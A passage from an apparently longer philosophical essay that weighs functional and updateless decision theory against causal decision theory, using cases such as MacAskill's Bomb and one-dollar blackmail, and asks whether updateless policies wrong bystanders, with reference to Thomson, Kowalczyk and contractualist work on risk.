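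In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it burns slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction. Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100, while followers of FDT take Left and burn to death.

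In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn (2022) argues for taking Left, assuming that the agent values her life at $1,000,000. An agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb will almost never see one, so her expected loss is far less than a trillionth of a cent. An agent who would take Right loses about $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values her life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

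Heighn answers the objection that the bomb is already there by saying that the agent's procedure also makes the decision inside the predictor, before anyone has filled the boxes. This fits FDT as Levinstein and Soares explain it: if her algorithm yields "Left", so does the simulation's, and the predictor leaves the box empty. But this only explains how the box could have been empty. The box in front of her has a bomb in it, and taking Left only shows that the predictor was wrong about her. Heighn accepts that one agent in a trillion trillion burns and counts the savings in all the other cases, but MacAskill's story includes only the agent facing the bomb.

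Heighn also compares Bomb to Parfit's hitchhiker, who must pay although she is already in the city. But the hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the agent in Bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left. Gauthier's later test distinguishes the two cases, since the agent in Bomb would have been better off without her disposition. Other defenders compare the agent in Bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that betting was irrational. But a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, while this agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost and must decide whether to pay when nobody can force her to.

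MacAskill's description leaves open what the simulation saw. One commenter pointed out that if it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, as anyone would. The agent's response to a bomb then did not influence the forecast, so under UDT she takes Right. The conflict arises only if the simulation saw a bomb.

Doubts about the story would also change the verdict. Suppose the chance that someone put the bomb there regardless of any forecast is s. If a life is worth $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left costs about s × $1,000,000, so under the updateless rule she takes Right if s is above 1 in 10,000. Few people who found a bomb and a note from a dead stranger would trust the story enough to take Left. These doubts make the theory less alarming in practice, but they don't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the agent has none.

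### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a more ordinary case. A man has done something that would ruin him if people found out. A blackmailer who predicts people's responses extremely well demands a single payment of $1. The man is certain that he will never be in this position again, so his answer can't influence future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. Under FDT he refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can't choose to avoid it.

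A commenter objected that FDT's advice depends on how often blackmailers make threats regardless of the likely answer. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and a share s of blackmailers do this. A policy of paying costs $1, while a policy of refusing costs s × $1,000,000 on average. Under FDT, the man should pay if s is more than one in a million. Schwarz accepted that FDT might recommend paying in some such cases. But the share could be smaller, and then a follower of FDT would accept ruin to save $1.

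The writer omnizoid, a critic of functional decision theory (FDT), describes a blackmailer who picks one victim a year, with only a 1 in 10^100 chance of picking someone who would refuse. Heighn notes in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* that FDT's recommendation depends on why that chance is so low. If the blackmailer threatens everyone and hardly anyone refuses, refusing protects nobody, so a follower of FDT pays. She refuses only if the blackmailer predicts her answer and uses that prediction to decide whether to threaten her.

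Schwarz offers another way to get the benefits of refusing. A man so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in refuses even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Similarly, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own won't betray her twin. Heighn objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it, as if a programmer improved a weak chess program by declaring the opening position a win. Schwarz can accept that these are different problems, since on his view refusing is rational only for someone with that much pride.

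### Lives that depend on a prediction

In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather have a miserable life than none. If he follows FDT, he has children, because he reasons that if FDT recommended having none, he would probably never have been born. If he follows CDT, he takes his own birth as given, has no children and lives happily.

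Heighn values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and supposes that the father's choice matches the son's 99% of the time. Under FDT, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and having none is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Under CDT, having children is worth $100,000 and having none is worth $1,000,000, because the son already exists.

Heighn argues that the comparison is unfair. The father follows FDT, so the son's birth depends on his decision only if he also follows FDT. If the father had followed CDT, a son who followed FDT would live happily without children, and a son who followed CDT would almost certainly not exist. In Heighn's fairer version, father and son follow the same theory. Followers of FDT then have miserable lives, and followers of CDT almost never exist.

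This is a good answer to Schwarz's claim that FDT leads to worse lives, but it is less help to a man who is already alive and would be making himself miserable for the sake of a birth that happened decades ago. One commenter made this point about Heighn's fairer version, adding that non-existence counts against CDT only if people should care about how many branches they exist in. Whether they should may depend on what they value, which a decision theory can't settle.

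Another reply is that the case may be impossible. If every father had children only because his own birth depended on that choice, there must have been a first father whose birth didn't depend on it, and he would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice.

A case from omnizoid avoids the complaint about fairness. In Heighn's description of it in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, a being that predicts behavior almost perfectly creates only people who it predicts will cut off their own legs once they exist. Existing with legs is better than existing without them, and either is better than not existing. The being cares only about what people will do, whichever theory they follow. Heighn accepts that a follower of FDT cuts off her legs, and again replies that her decision procedure also makes the decision in the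 being's head, before it creates her.

omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, answers that people make decisions only after they exist, and by then nothing they do can stop them from existing. He thinks the real disagreement is over Heighn's claim that "what type of agent do I want to be?" and "what should I do here?" are the same question. Heighn's reason is that nobody can do something without being the type of agent who does it. That is true, but the type and the act can have different benefits. Being someone who would cut off her legs got this woman created, while actually cutting them off gets her nothing.

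### What it means to do better

Supporters of following through can argue that people who do so are better off on average, because predictors fill their boxes and blackmailers leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that supporters of any of these theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents wanted to hide from their children.

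A related argument is that CDT is unstable. Someone who follows it and expects to need a lift across the desert would pay to become a different kind of agent, whereas a follower of FDT would have no reason to change.

MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed something else. Even without that danger, she would do best with rough rules, because nobody can calculate expected values for every decision. He distinguishes the standard for whether an act is right from the method people should use to decide. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but players also need advice such as not bringing out the queen too early.

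MacAskill therefore suggests using CDT to judge acts and dispositions separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. When such a person cooperates, she acts irrationally because of a disposition that is rational to have.

Defenders of FDT answer that their claim about success covers only fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents choose and not on which theory they use. This excludes omnizoid's example of a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. But Schwarz points out that nobody has an independent definition of fairness that always favours FDT. A supporter of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on what is in a box the agent can't affect.

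Schwarz also shows that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing blackmail, followers of CDT do better, but selfish followers of FDT often do better if we also count the times when nobody blackmails them. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

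In a reply to MacAskill, the AI researcher Abram Demski gave a more precise measure, expected value according to the agent's prior. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents would come to face it. In Bomb, they face it because of a predictor who almost never makes mistakes, so taking Left has the higher expected value.

MacAskill had argued that Demski's measure leads to silly choices. If, under your prior, you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but you have since learned that you prefer hummus, you would apparently have to choose avocado. Demski rightly answered that, even judged by your prior, eating whichever you turn out to prefer is a better policy than always eating avocado. But the measure can't settle the dispute, because it is exactly what updateless agents maximise.

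The argument from instability is harder to dismiss, because it relies on the CDT follower's own judgement about which theory to follow. But she would want to become an agent who responds only to predictions that others make after she changes, so the argument doesn't lead her to adopt FDT in full. Wanting to become a certain kind of agent also doesn't show that such an agent acts rationally. In Parfit's example, a father has good reason to make himself insane, but it is still irrational for him to beat his children once he is.

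Critics have the strongest case in Bomb and counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows that the benefits occur only in branches that aren't real. The hitchhiker and the woman who cuts off her legs have both actually benefited from being the kind of agent they are, so critics of their acts have to argue that a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act. Many people will find this argument convincing about the legs but less convincing about paying the driver.

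### When someone else bears the loss

These arguments mostly concern agents who bear the consequences of their own policies. In a constructed version of Bomb, taking Left burns a stranger in the next room instead of the agent. She values his life at $1,000,000, and the case is otherwise unchanged. Under the updateless rule, she takes Left, which kills him and leaves her $100 richer than taking Right would. The policy exposed him to far less risk than her driving past his house would, but she now knows that taking Left will kill him.

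In version A of the mugging, the agent gains nothing no matter what she does. Suppose 1,000 agents face it, each with their own coin, predictor and bystanders. As before, complying does 1 unit of harm, the possible benefit is 10 units, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The table gives the expected totals if half the coins land heads.

| What is counted | All comply | All refuse |
|---|---|---|
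| The agents themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone affected, after heads or tails | +4,000 | +500 |
| Bystanders after tails | −500 | 0 |

The agents' own success no longer gives any reason to comply. Supporters must instead argue that the people these agents care about do better on average. If all 1,000 agents exist, real people do better on average. If the agents also share a decision procedure, each agent's choice is linked to the predictions about the others, and the people who gain are real, though the agent cannot causally affect them. If there is only one agent and one coin, which has landed tails, the average includes a benefit that never happened.

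The argument from instability works as well as it did before. If the predictor has not yet made the forecast, a follower of CDT who cares about everyone equally would bind herself before the toss to harm the bystanders on tails. But the principle of guaranteed payoffs also still applies, because once the coin lands tails, she knows that complying will only do harm.

MacAskill's approach lets us say that she has the right disposition and that the harmful act is irrational. But the bystanders are still harmed if her disposition is so firm that she acts on it anyway. An agent who has no settled disposition and is deciding after the coin lands tails can refuse to harm them.

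Schwarz's idea of changing what people care about is less promising here. In the three-site case, the program already values every life equally, but under CDT it does not press. A government whose pride kept it from paying kidnappers would have to care more about its pride than about the hostages' lives. It would resemble Kavka's defender, who has to corrupt herself before she can threaten innocent people.

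### Whether the agent could be the simulation

Someone who thinks she might be the predictor's simulation can sometimes follow through without giving up CDT. Cooper and colleagues suggest it may be reasonable for her to think this even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. If an agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself and allow that she might be it. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, provided the simulation cares about what the real agent gets.

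Her choice under CDT can depend on how she divides her confidence between being the simulation and being the real agent. Suppose the predictor simulates her half the time and otherwise guesses, and is right 75% of the time. She could be the simulation, the real agent in a world with a simulation, or the real agent in a world without one. One rule, called thirding, gives each possibility a probability of one third. Another, called halfing, keeps the probability that there is a simulation at one half, so she has only a one-quarter chance of being it. If taking one box costs 1 and the prize is b, taking one box is the better policy when b is above 2. Under CDT, an agent who uses thirding takes one box in exactly those cases, while an agent who uses halfing does so only when b is above 3.

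The same reasoning can support opposite choices in Bomb. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb. An agent who expects to take Right is about as likely to be real as simulated, so she takes Right because taking Left would mean roughly an even chance of burning to death. An agent who expects to take Left would almost never see a real bomb. If she sees a bomb, she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real agent $100. Under CDT, either choice is permissible for someone who expects to make it.

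Cooper and colleagues give an example where CDT permits the worst policy as well as the best. Dorothea and her twin Theodora can each cooperate or defect. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect, and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice before she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise done the opposite. If Dorothea uses thirding, she thinks she is six times as likely to be one of these six simulations as to be the real Dorothea.

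| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |

CDT permits all three of these policies. The first is the best available and the last is the worst. So even if uncertainty about being simulated makes the best policy permissible, an agent may need a further reason to choose it.

When a tiny change in the agent's policy comes with a jump in others' behaviour, this approach sometimes can't make the best policy permissible. Cooper and colleagues prove this for every way of dividing her confidence that gives some weight to being each exact copy of her that might exist, and none to situations she knows never arise.

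Some people are sure they aren't simulations. A commenter told Schwarz that a person who refuses blackmail is very likely a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answered that he was certain he was real and that nothing he did could change that. Another critic argued in 2026 that we can suppose the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone conscious knows she isn't the simulation. One reply was that if she can detect and act on this difference, the simulation won't reliably predict what she does.

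The critic also argued that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the real agent. This objection matters less when the agent cares about other people, as the hospital case showed. But believing that one is probably simulated can make it dangerously easy to hurt people. In the version of Bomb with the stranger, an agent who expects to take Left would be almost certain that the man next door wasn't real, but if she took Left and was wrong, he would burn to death.

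### Whether the dispute is about a word

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks academic philosophers are uninterested in theories like FDT largely because of a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for. A commenter on omnizoid's post asked omnizoid to explain the dispute without using the word "rational". Both sides seem to agree that followers of FDT get more money in Newcomb's problem and face less blackmail, and that followers of CDT do better once someone has blackmailed them. Another commenter suggested that the two sides are answering different questions, with followers of CDT asking which act is most useful in the present situation and followers of FDT asking which decision procedure is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. The agent in Bomb still has to take one of the boxes, and knowing both answers doesn't tell her which one to act on.

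The critic who restated the case against FDT in 2026 argues that decision theory is only about the first question. He says FDT might describe useful dispositions or a good way to program an AI, but that these are separate subjects. Some people replied that he was winning the argument by defining decision theory this way.

He also argues that FDT gives no definite advice. An agent using it has to imagine her decision procedure giving an output that it mathematically can't give, and then work out how other procedures would differ as a result. The critic thinks there is no fact about this unless the procedures are exactly the same. MacAskill had already questioned whether there is a fact even about when two procedures are the same. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It might be doing a different calculation, or the minus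 sign might mean "positive" in that country.

Defenders replied that causation is also hard to define. It is, but people can test causal claims with experiments, and nobody has an equally good way to test claims about what would follow from an impossible output. Another reply was that two programs are linked if learning what one does helps you work out what the other will do. This handles the foreign calculator, but it may also count mere correlations as links, like the one between smoking and the lesion, which FDT is supposed to ignore.

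The uncertainty matters when people could get hurt. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of FDT, this predictor isn't running the agent's procedure, so the agent takes both boxes. Suppose two predictors in version A are equally accurate, but one simulates the agent and the other relies on her nationality. Under FDT, she could harm the bystanders if she faces the first predictor but refuse if she faces the second. She would therefore need to know a lot about how the predictor works before hurting anyone.

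The proposal to call the subject "commitment theory" could settle part of the dispute. An agent would resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. She could then agree with MacAskill that taking Left in Bomb is irrational, but take it anyway out of loyalty to her past self. The proposer says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with her life at stake, and doubts that the approach avoids every puzzle about other realities.

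The proposal also gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to follow through. If she did make it, loyalty to her past self may explain why she would let herself burn. In version A, acting on that loyalty harms the bystanders, and she made the commitment without asking them.

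## Deciding whether those who pay are wronged

Whether an act is rational is a separate question from whether it wrongs someone. If a man cares only about money and can safely poison his uncle for an inheritance, a decision theory may well recommend the poison, because it takes his aims as given, but he would still wrong his uncle. Critics say the person who burns to death in Bomb to save $100 acts irrationally, but she wrongs no one else. So even if it is rational for an updateless agent to harm the bystanders in version A, that doesn't settle whether she may do so.

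The agent's concern for everyone's welfare doesn't settle whether she wrongs the bystanders by complying. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. Most deontologists accept constraints, which are moral rules against harming some people to help others. A deontologist could agree that complying is the policy with the highest expected value and still think that complying wrongs the bystanders.

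### Interests in advance

The best moral defence of such a policy is that it was in the victims' own interest before anyone knew who they would be. In a constructed example, six people lie asleep in identical sealed pods. Five of the pods are about to lose power, which will kill the people inside. An engineer can keep those five running by cutting off the sixth. A lottery assigned the pods and put Ana in the sixth, but nobody has seen the result.

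| | Engineer does nothing | Engineer cuts off the sixth pod |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Each person's risk of death before the lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Ana's risk, given where she is | 0 | 1 |
| Risk for each of the others, given where they are | 1 | 0 |

The engineer kills Ana if he cuts off her pod. But he could have told her before the lottery that this policy would reduce her risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, and she would have had good reason to want it.

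The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) defends a similar verdict in *The Realm of Rights*. A runaway trolley is heading for five track workmen, and a passer-by can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks the passer-by may turn it if the workmen drew lots for their positions that morning. Early that morning, each of the six had a better chance of surviving the day if the passer-by would later turn the trolley, although by the afternoon the man on the side track would object. Thomson judges the act from an earlier standpoint, much as an updateless agent does, though she asks whether the act is permissible, not whether it is rational.

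The lottery is essential to her argument. Suppose that some workmen, the Beam Fitters, always work alone. Turning trolleys towards people who are alone only makes the Beam Fitters less safe, so they never had a reason to welcome the practice. Thomson also thinks a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. Healthy adults have never been in the position the workmen were in before the lottery, because they know they are healthy and their health depends partly on how they live. If organ failure struck purely at random and people didn't mind dying in this way, she thinks it would be permissible for the surgeon to operate.

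### People in suitcases

More recent work tests this defence on cases where nobody knows who is in which position. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even where constraints seem to forbid it. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, reduces one of Hare's cases to three people in suitcases. Two suitcases are on a railway track in the path of a trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Toppling the third onto the track would stop the trolley but kill the person inside. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so toppling it cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

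Hare's argument derives the group's interest from its members' interests. Kowalczyk's version adds a second track with its own trolley and three suitcases of sand. The agent can swap any of the people with the sand in the matching place on the second track, where the suitcase on the footbridge will then fall and stop the trolley. Moving the first person cuts her risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so it seems the agent should do it. The same is true of the second and the third. Moving all three has the same effect as toppling the original suitcase, so it would be strange to help everyone in three steps but refuse to do it in one.

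Many people would topple the suitcase while it is closed, but wouldn't push someone they can see. Kowalczyk calls this position ex-ante deontology. It permits an act that harms some people to help others only if the act improves everyone's prospects given what is known at the time. He shows that this leads to trouble when the agent has to act more than once. Suppose the lever is so stiff that the agent must push it from noon until quarter past one, and the suitcases open at one. She starts, because pushing improves everyone's prospects. At one she sees whom she is about to kill and stops. Two people die anyway, and the third is shaken by having come so close to death, so the agent should never have started.

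She could try to avoid this by anticipating what she will do later, but in another version this leads her to cause needless distress. The lever works at once, and she can topple the suitcase at noon or at one. If she topples it at noon, the two survivors will have to listen to an hour of screaming. Waiting would be better for them, but she knows that she will refuse to topple it once the suitcases are open, so she topples it at noon.

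An agent who sticks to the plan that was best for everyone at noon avoids both problems. She waits, and then topples the suitcase even though she can see who is inside. Of these positions, hers is the closest to updateless choice, and Kowalczyk has three objections to it. First, whether she may kill a particular person today could depend on whether someone knew thirty years ago where that person would be standing. Second, there is no obvious limit to how far back she should look. Third, people could no longer trust their conviction that it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge, since the push might once have been in everyone's interest.

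*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* adds the case of an agent who can't remember whether she once committed herself to pushing. The victim's death will be painful if she did and painless if she didn't. An agent bound only by real commitments should therefore push only if the death will be painful. An updateless agent escapes this objection because her choice doesn't depend on whether she ever made the commitment. She is more vulnerable to the objection about how far back to look, since her standpoint may be one that nobody ever occupied.

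In *People in Suitcases*, the published version of the chapter, Kowalczyk (2022) concludes that we must choose between ordinary deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and he favours the latter. He thinks that if it is right to topple the closed suitcase, it is also right to push the person one can see.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) offers deontologists another option. Contractualism holds that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to each person it affects. Frick judges whether an act is justifiable by people's prospects beforehand, but he adds a decomposition test, which requires every later step of a plan to be permissible when the agent reaches it. A vaccine that protects a million children and kills one of them by chance can pass, because nobody has to single out a child. A plan to draw lots and then kill the loser fails if killing that person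 would be wrong once the lots are drawn. Updateless policies often fail this test, because they may require a last step that the agent can't justify to the person it affects.

### Identified victims

Suppose the lids of the pods turn transparent before the engineer acts, and he sees Ana, who is in no danger unless he puts her in it. She can object that whatever her chances were before the lottery, he would now be killing her, and that she gets nothing in return. If her objection is right, the advance defence works only while the victims are unknown.

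A commenter on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* replies that you do know whom you will kill, namely the person in the suitcase. Learning her name doesn't change what the act does to her. But this reply could equally show that cutting off the pod was already wrong while the lid was opaque. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) defends a form of contractualism that discounts people's complaints only for objective risk. On that view, the engineer can't treat Ana's death as a one-in-six chance once the lottery is over, because who will die is no longer a matter of chance.

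Another reply is that identifying someone is a matter of degree. Hare imagines an ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. Seeing the ear doesn't seem enough to make toppling the suitcase wrong, and neither does learning any one further fact, such as the person's height or childhood nickname. If knowing who was inside did make it wrong, an agent who wanted to save lives would also have a reason to shut her eyes before pushing, or even to blind herself.

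An updateless agent has no such reason, since seeing the victim doesn't change which policy was best. This makes her more consistent than someone who would kill only with closed eyes. It also means that learning who the victim is can't lead her to give that person more protection than the policy already does.

### The separateness of persons

The other main objection is that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another. In an example from Steuwer, a family could move to the city so that a child can have an arduous treatment for a painful disability. The move is permissible if the child will benefit more than it suffers, but if a healthy sibling bears the burden instead, comparing the benefit with the burden no longer seems enough. Steuwer finds one of the first clear statements of this idea in a 1963 book by Gauthier, who later argued that it could be rational to carry out a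 threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick based moral constraints on the same idea, saying that someone we use for others' benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

Defenders of the advance view reply that they are not trading Ana's life for five others. They say that, before the lottery, the plan reduced her own risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, and did the same for each of the others. The political philosopher Brian Barry answered arguments of this kind by accepting that he might have agreed to a principle if he hadn't known who he was, and asking, "So what?" Kowalczyk responds that people in the suitcase cases really don't know where they are, so nobody has to pretend, and that an agent who makes a plan for them at that point should carry it out.

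This response is less convincing for updateless choice. Neither Thomson nor Kowalczyk discusses predictors, so applying their arguments to version A extends them to cases they didn't consider. An important difference is that the engineer saves five people by cutting off Ana's pod, whereas the agent who complies after tails helps nobody. Even someone who rejects constraints, and would push a person she can see to save two others, could still refuse to harm the bystanders, because harming them saves nobody in her branch.

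The updateless sum adds gains and losses across branches much as utilitarianism adds them across people. A child who undergoes a treatment is compensated by its benefits later in life. But a bystander who suffers after the coin lands tails never receives the gain from heads, even if it would have gone to her. Someone who doubts that a gain to one person can compensate another may also doubt that a gain in a branch that didn't occur can compensate anyone.

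How the benefit is distributed could matter too. Thomson holds that an agent may infringe someone's rights only if the gain to at least one other person would be enough by itself to justify it. On this view, the agent couldn't justify breaking a bystander's arm by adding up millions of relieved headaches, however large b becomes. Nor would Thomson allow killing one person to save billions. She recognises that this is a very strong claim and that some people get nervous when the numbers are large.

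### Whether the victims stood to gain

Even if the advance defence is accepted, it applies only to victims who had something to gain. The bystanders in version A had something to gain only if they are also the people the predictor would have helped on heads. The table uses the earlier figures.

| Who is affected | Prospects if she would comply | Prospects if she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The same people on heads and tails | 4 | 0.5 |
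| Different people: the bystanders | −0.5 | 0 |
| Different people: those helped on heads | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If they are the same people, they are like the workmen before the lottery, and the policy is much better for them. If they are different people, the bystanders are like the Beam Fitters. The total and the updateless recommendation are the same in both cases, but in the second the agent can't tell the bystanders that the policy was ever good for them.

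The same question arises for identical deciders. In the three-site case, nine of the thirteen people die if no copy presses its button, and four die if all three do. If a lottery had assigned the thirteen to their places, pressing would reduce each person's risk of death from 9/13 to 4/13. But for people who have always lived at the first or second site, pressing raises the risk from 0 to 1. The civilians in the deterrence example are in a similar position.

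Hostages are a mixed case, because a policy of refusing ransoms also makes travellers less likely to be taken. Suppose a hostage whose ransom is paid still suffers harm c in captivity. With the earlier figures, travellers then expect to lose 0.5c a year if the policy is to pay and 2 if it is to refuse, so refusing is better for them when c is above 4.

Some updateless policies also rely on a standpoint that no victim ever occupied. By Thomson's reasoning about the surgeon, a bet on the colour of the sky could never have been to the bystanders' advantage. A bet on a digit of pi might have been to their advantage while nobody knew the digit. On Steuwer's view it would not have been, because the digit involves no objective chance.

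Even when a gamble was in everyone's interest, the person who loses may deserve compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a contractualism based on people's prospects before the gamble can't explain why. In the pods case, the five survivors could support Ana's family. In version A, nobody gains if the coin lands tails, so the agent would have to compensate the bystanders herself.

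### People who exist in only one branch

Advance prospects are harder to assess for people who exist in only one branch. Suppose first that the coin alone determines whether the bystanders exist, and that they exist only on tails. They couldn't have gained on heads, and the policy of complying makes their lives worse without making them more likely to be born, so the policy was never in their interest.

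In a hypothetical case where the policy does affect who exists, a predictor creates a child only if it expects the agent to harm the child later. The child's life would be worth 50 to the child, the harm takes away 10, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If non-existence counts as zero, the policy of harming gives the child an expected value of 0.9 × 40 = 36, while the policy of refusing gives 0.1 × 50 = 5, because the predictor sometimes creates a child by mistake. The agent could argue that the policy of harming was far better for the child than the policy of refusing.

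This argument depends on what a chance of non-existence is worth to an individual, which Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, calls the risky existential question. The 36 and the 5 are comparable only because the example gives non-existence a value. Many people think that life can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. If they are right, the policy can't have improved the child's prospects, while the harm of 10 is certainly bad for the child. Thomas explores several ways to combine this view with risk and finds problems with all of them. Until someone has a better answer, "you wouldn't exist otherwise" is a weak excuse for hurting an existing person whom the agent could leave alone.

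Suppose the people who would gain exist only if the coin lands heads. After tails, the bystanders have a complaint if the decider complies, but no actual person has one if the decider refuses.

### Consent

The person who pays Omega $100 commits only her own money, while the agent in version A commits the welfare of people who never agreed to it. One commenter on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* says that the only person you may sacrifice without consent is yourself.

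Thomson thinks people's real advantage matters, not whether they would have consented. If a tree has crushed an unconscious man's leg and he will die without an amputation, a doctor may operate because it is good for him. Asking whether he would agree is at most a way of finding out whether it is good for him. If his religion forbids surgery and is central to his life, the operation may be bad for him on balance, and the doctor must not proceed. The workmen never agreed to anything either, but in the morning it was to their advantage that the trolley would be turned.

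The comparison with the doctor is limited because the amputation is still good for the patient when the doctor performs it, whereas turning the trolley is no longer good for the man on the side track. Thomson calls this the central knot of the problem. She answers that what benefited everyone in the morning was precisely that the passer-by would turn the trolley later, when one of them would have reason to object. The bystanders in version A can also object when the time comes. Thomson's reasoning suggests that their objection might not be decisive if they would have gained on heads, but she gives the agent no reason to override it if they wouldn't have.

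Real consent would be much better where the agent can get it. Another commenter imagines seven friends whom a mad scientist will assign at random to the roles in a trolley problem. They have time to talk first, and the obvious agreement is that whoever ends up at the lever will pull it. The man on the side track has then accepted the risk himself. The commenter warns that in real life, people more likely to be sacrificed might never have agreed.

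Thomson notes that an agent who can ask for permission in advance has a way to do good without infringing anyone's rights. A government can therefore warn travellers before they leave that it will not pay ransoms, and let them decide whether to go. But an agent who first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed can ask the bystanders only once they know that they will get nothing.

### Harm done by copies and predictors

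Constraints usually apply to what an agent does herself. They forbid her to kill, but don't require her to minimise killing by everyone. Thomson says that you may not cut up one person even to stop the Mafia from killing five. It is less clear what constraints require when the other killer is a copy of the agent, or when a predictor does harm because of what she would do.

In version A the agent harms people herself, whereas in version B the predictor harms them. The updateless formulas for the two versions mirror each other, but complying in version A breaks a constraint, while taking the gain in version B doesn't seem to, because all she does to anyone is help them. The predictor chose to make its treatment of other people depend on her, much like a man who says he will kick his dog if his neighbour sings. The neighbour might stay quiet out of kindness to the dog, but the man would be the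 one mistreating it.

Kowalczyk would probably find this distinction suspicious. He accuses some deontologists of "causal fetishism", meaning that they care more about how a harm comes about than about the people it affects. People suffer as much when the predictor hurts them as when the agent does. But after the coin lands tails, the bystanders in version A will actually suffer if she complies, while the predictor in version B has hurt nobody. A deontologist could point to that difference as well as to who does the harm.

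It is harder for an agent to disown what her copy does. In the three-site case, the copy that kills three people at the second site has the same purposes and reasoning as the agent. If she follows FDT, she already counts the nine lives saved at the third site as a reason to press, so she can't then say that the three deaths are someone else's doing. On this view, pressing makes her responsible for four deaths instead of one, and a constraint on killing counts even more strongly against it. If she follows CDT, she is responsible only for the death at her own site, but she also saves nobody and so has no reason to press.

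If the copy at the third site presses, it saves nine people and kills nobody nearby. If constraints cover only what each copy causes, this copy may press, but the other two may not. Since the three can't act differently, either the other two break a constraint or the third fails to save nine people it was allowed to save. If constraints also cover what an agent's copies do, none of the three may press, and the nine people die. The first reading fits ordinary morality better, since people normally answer for their own acts, but ordinary morality developed among people who never had to decide for an exact copy.
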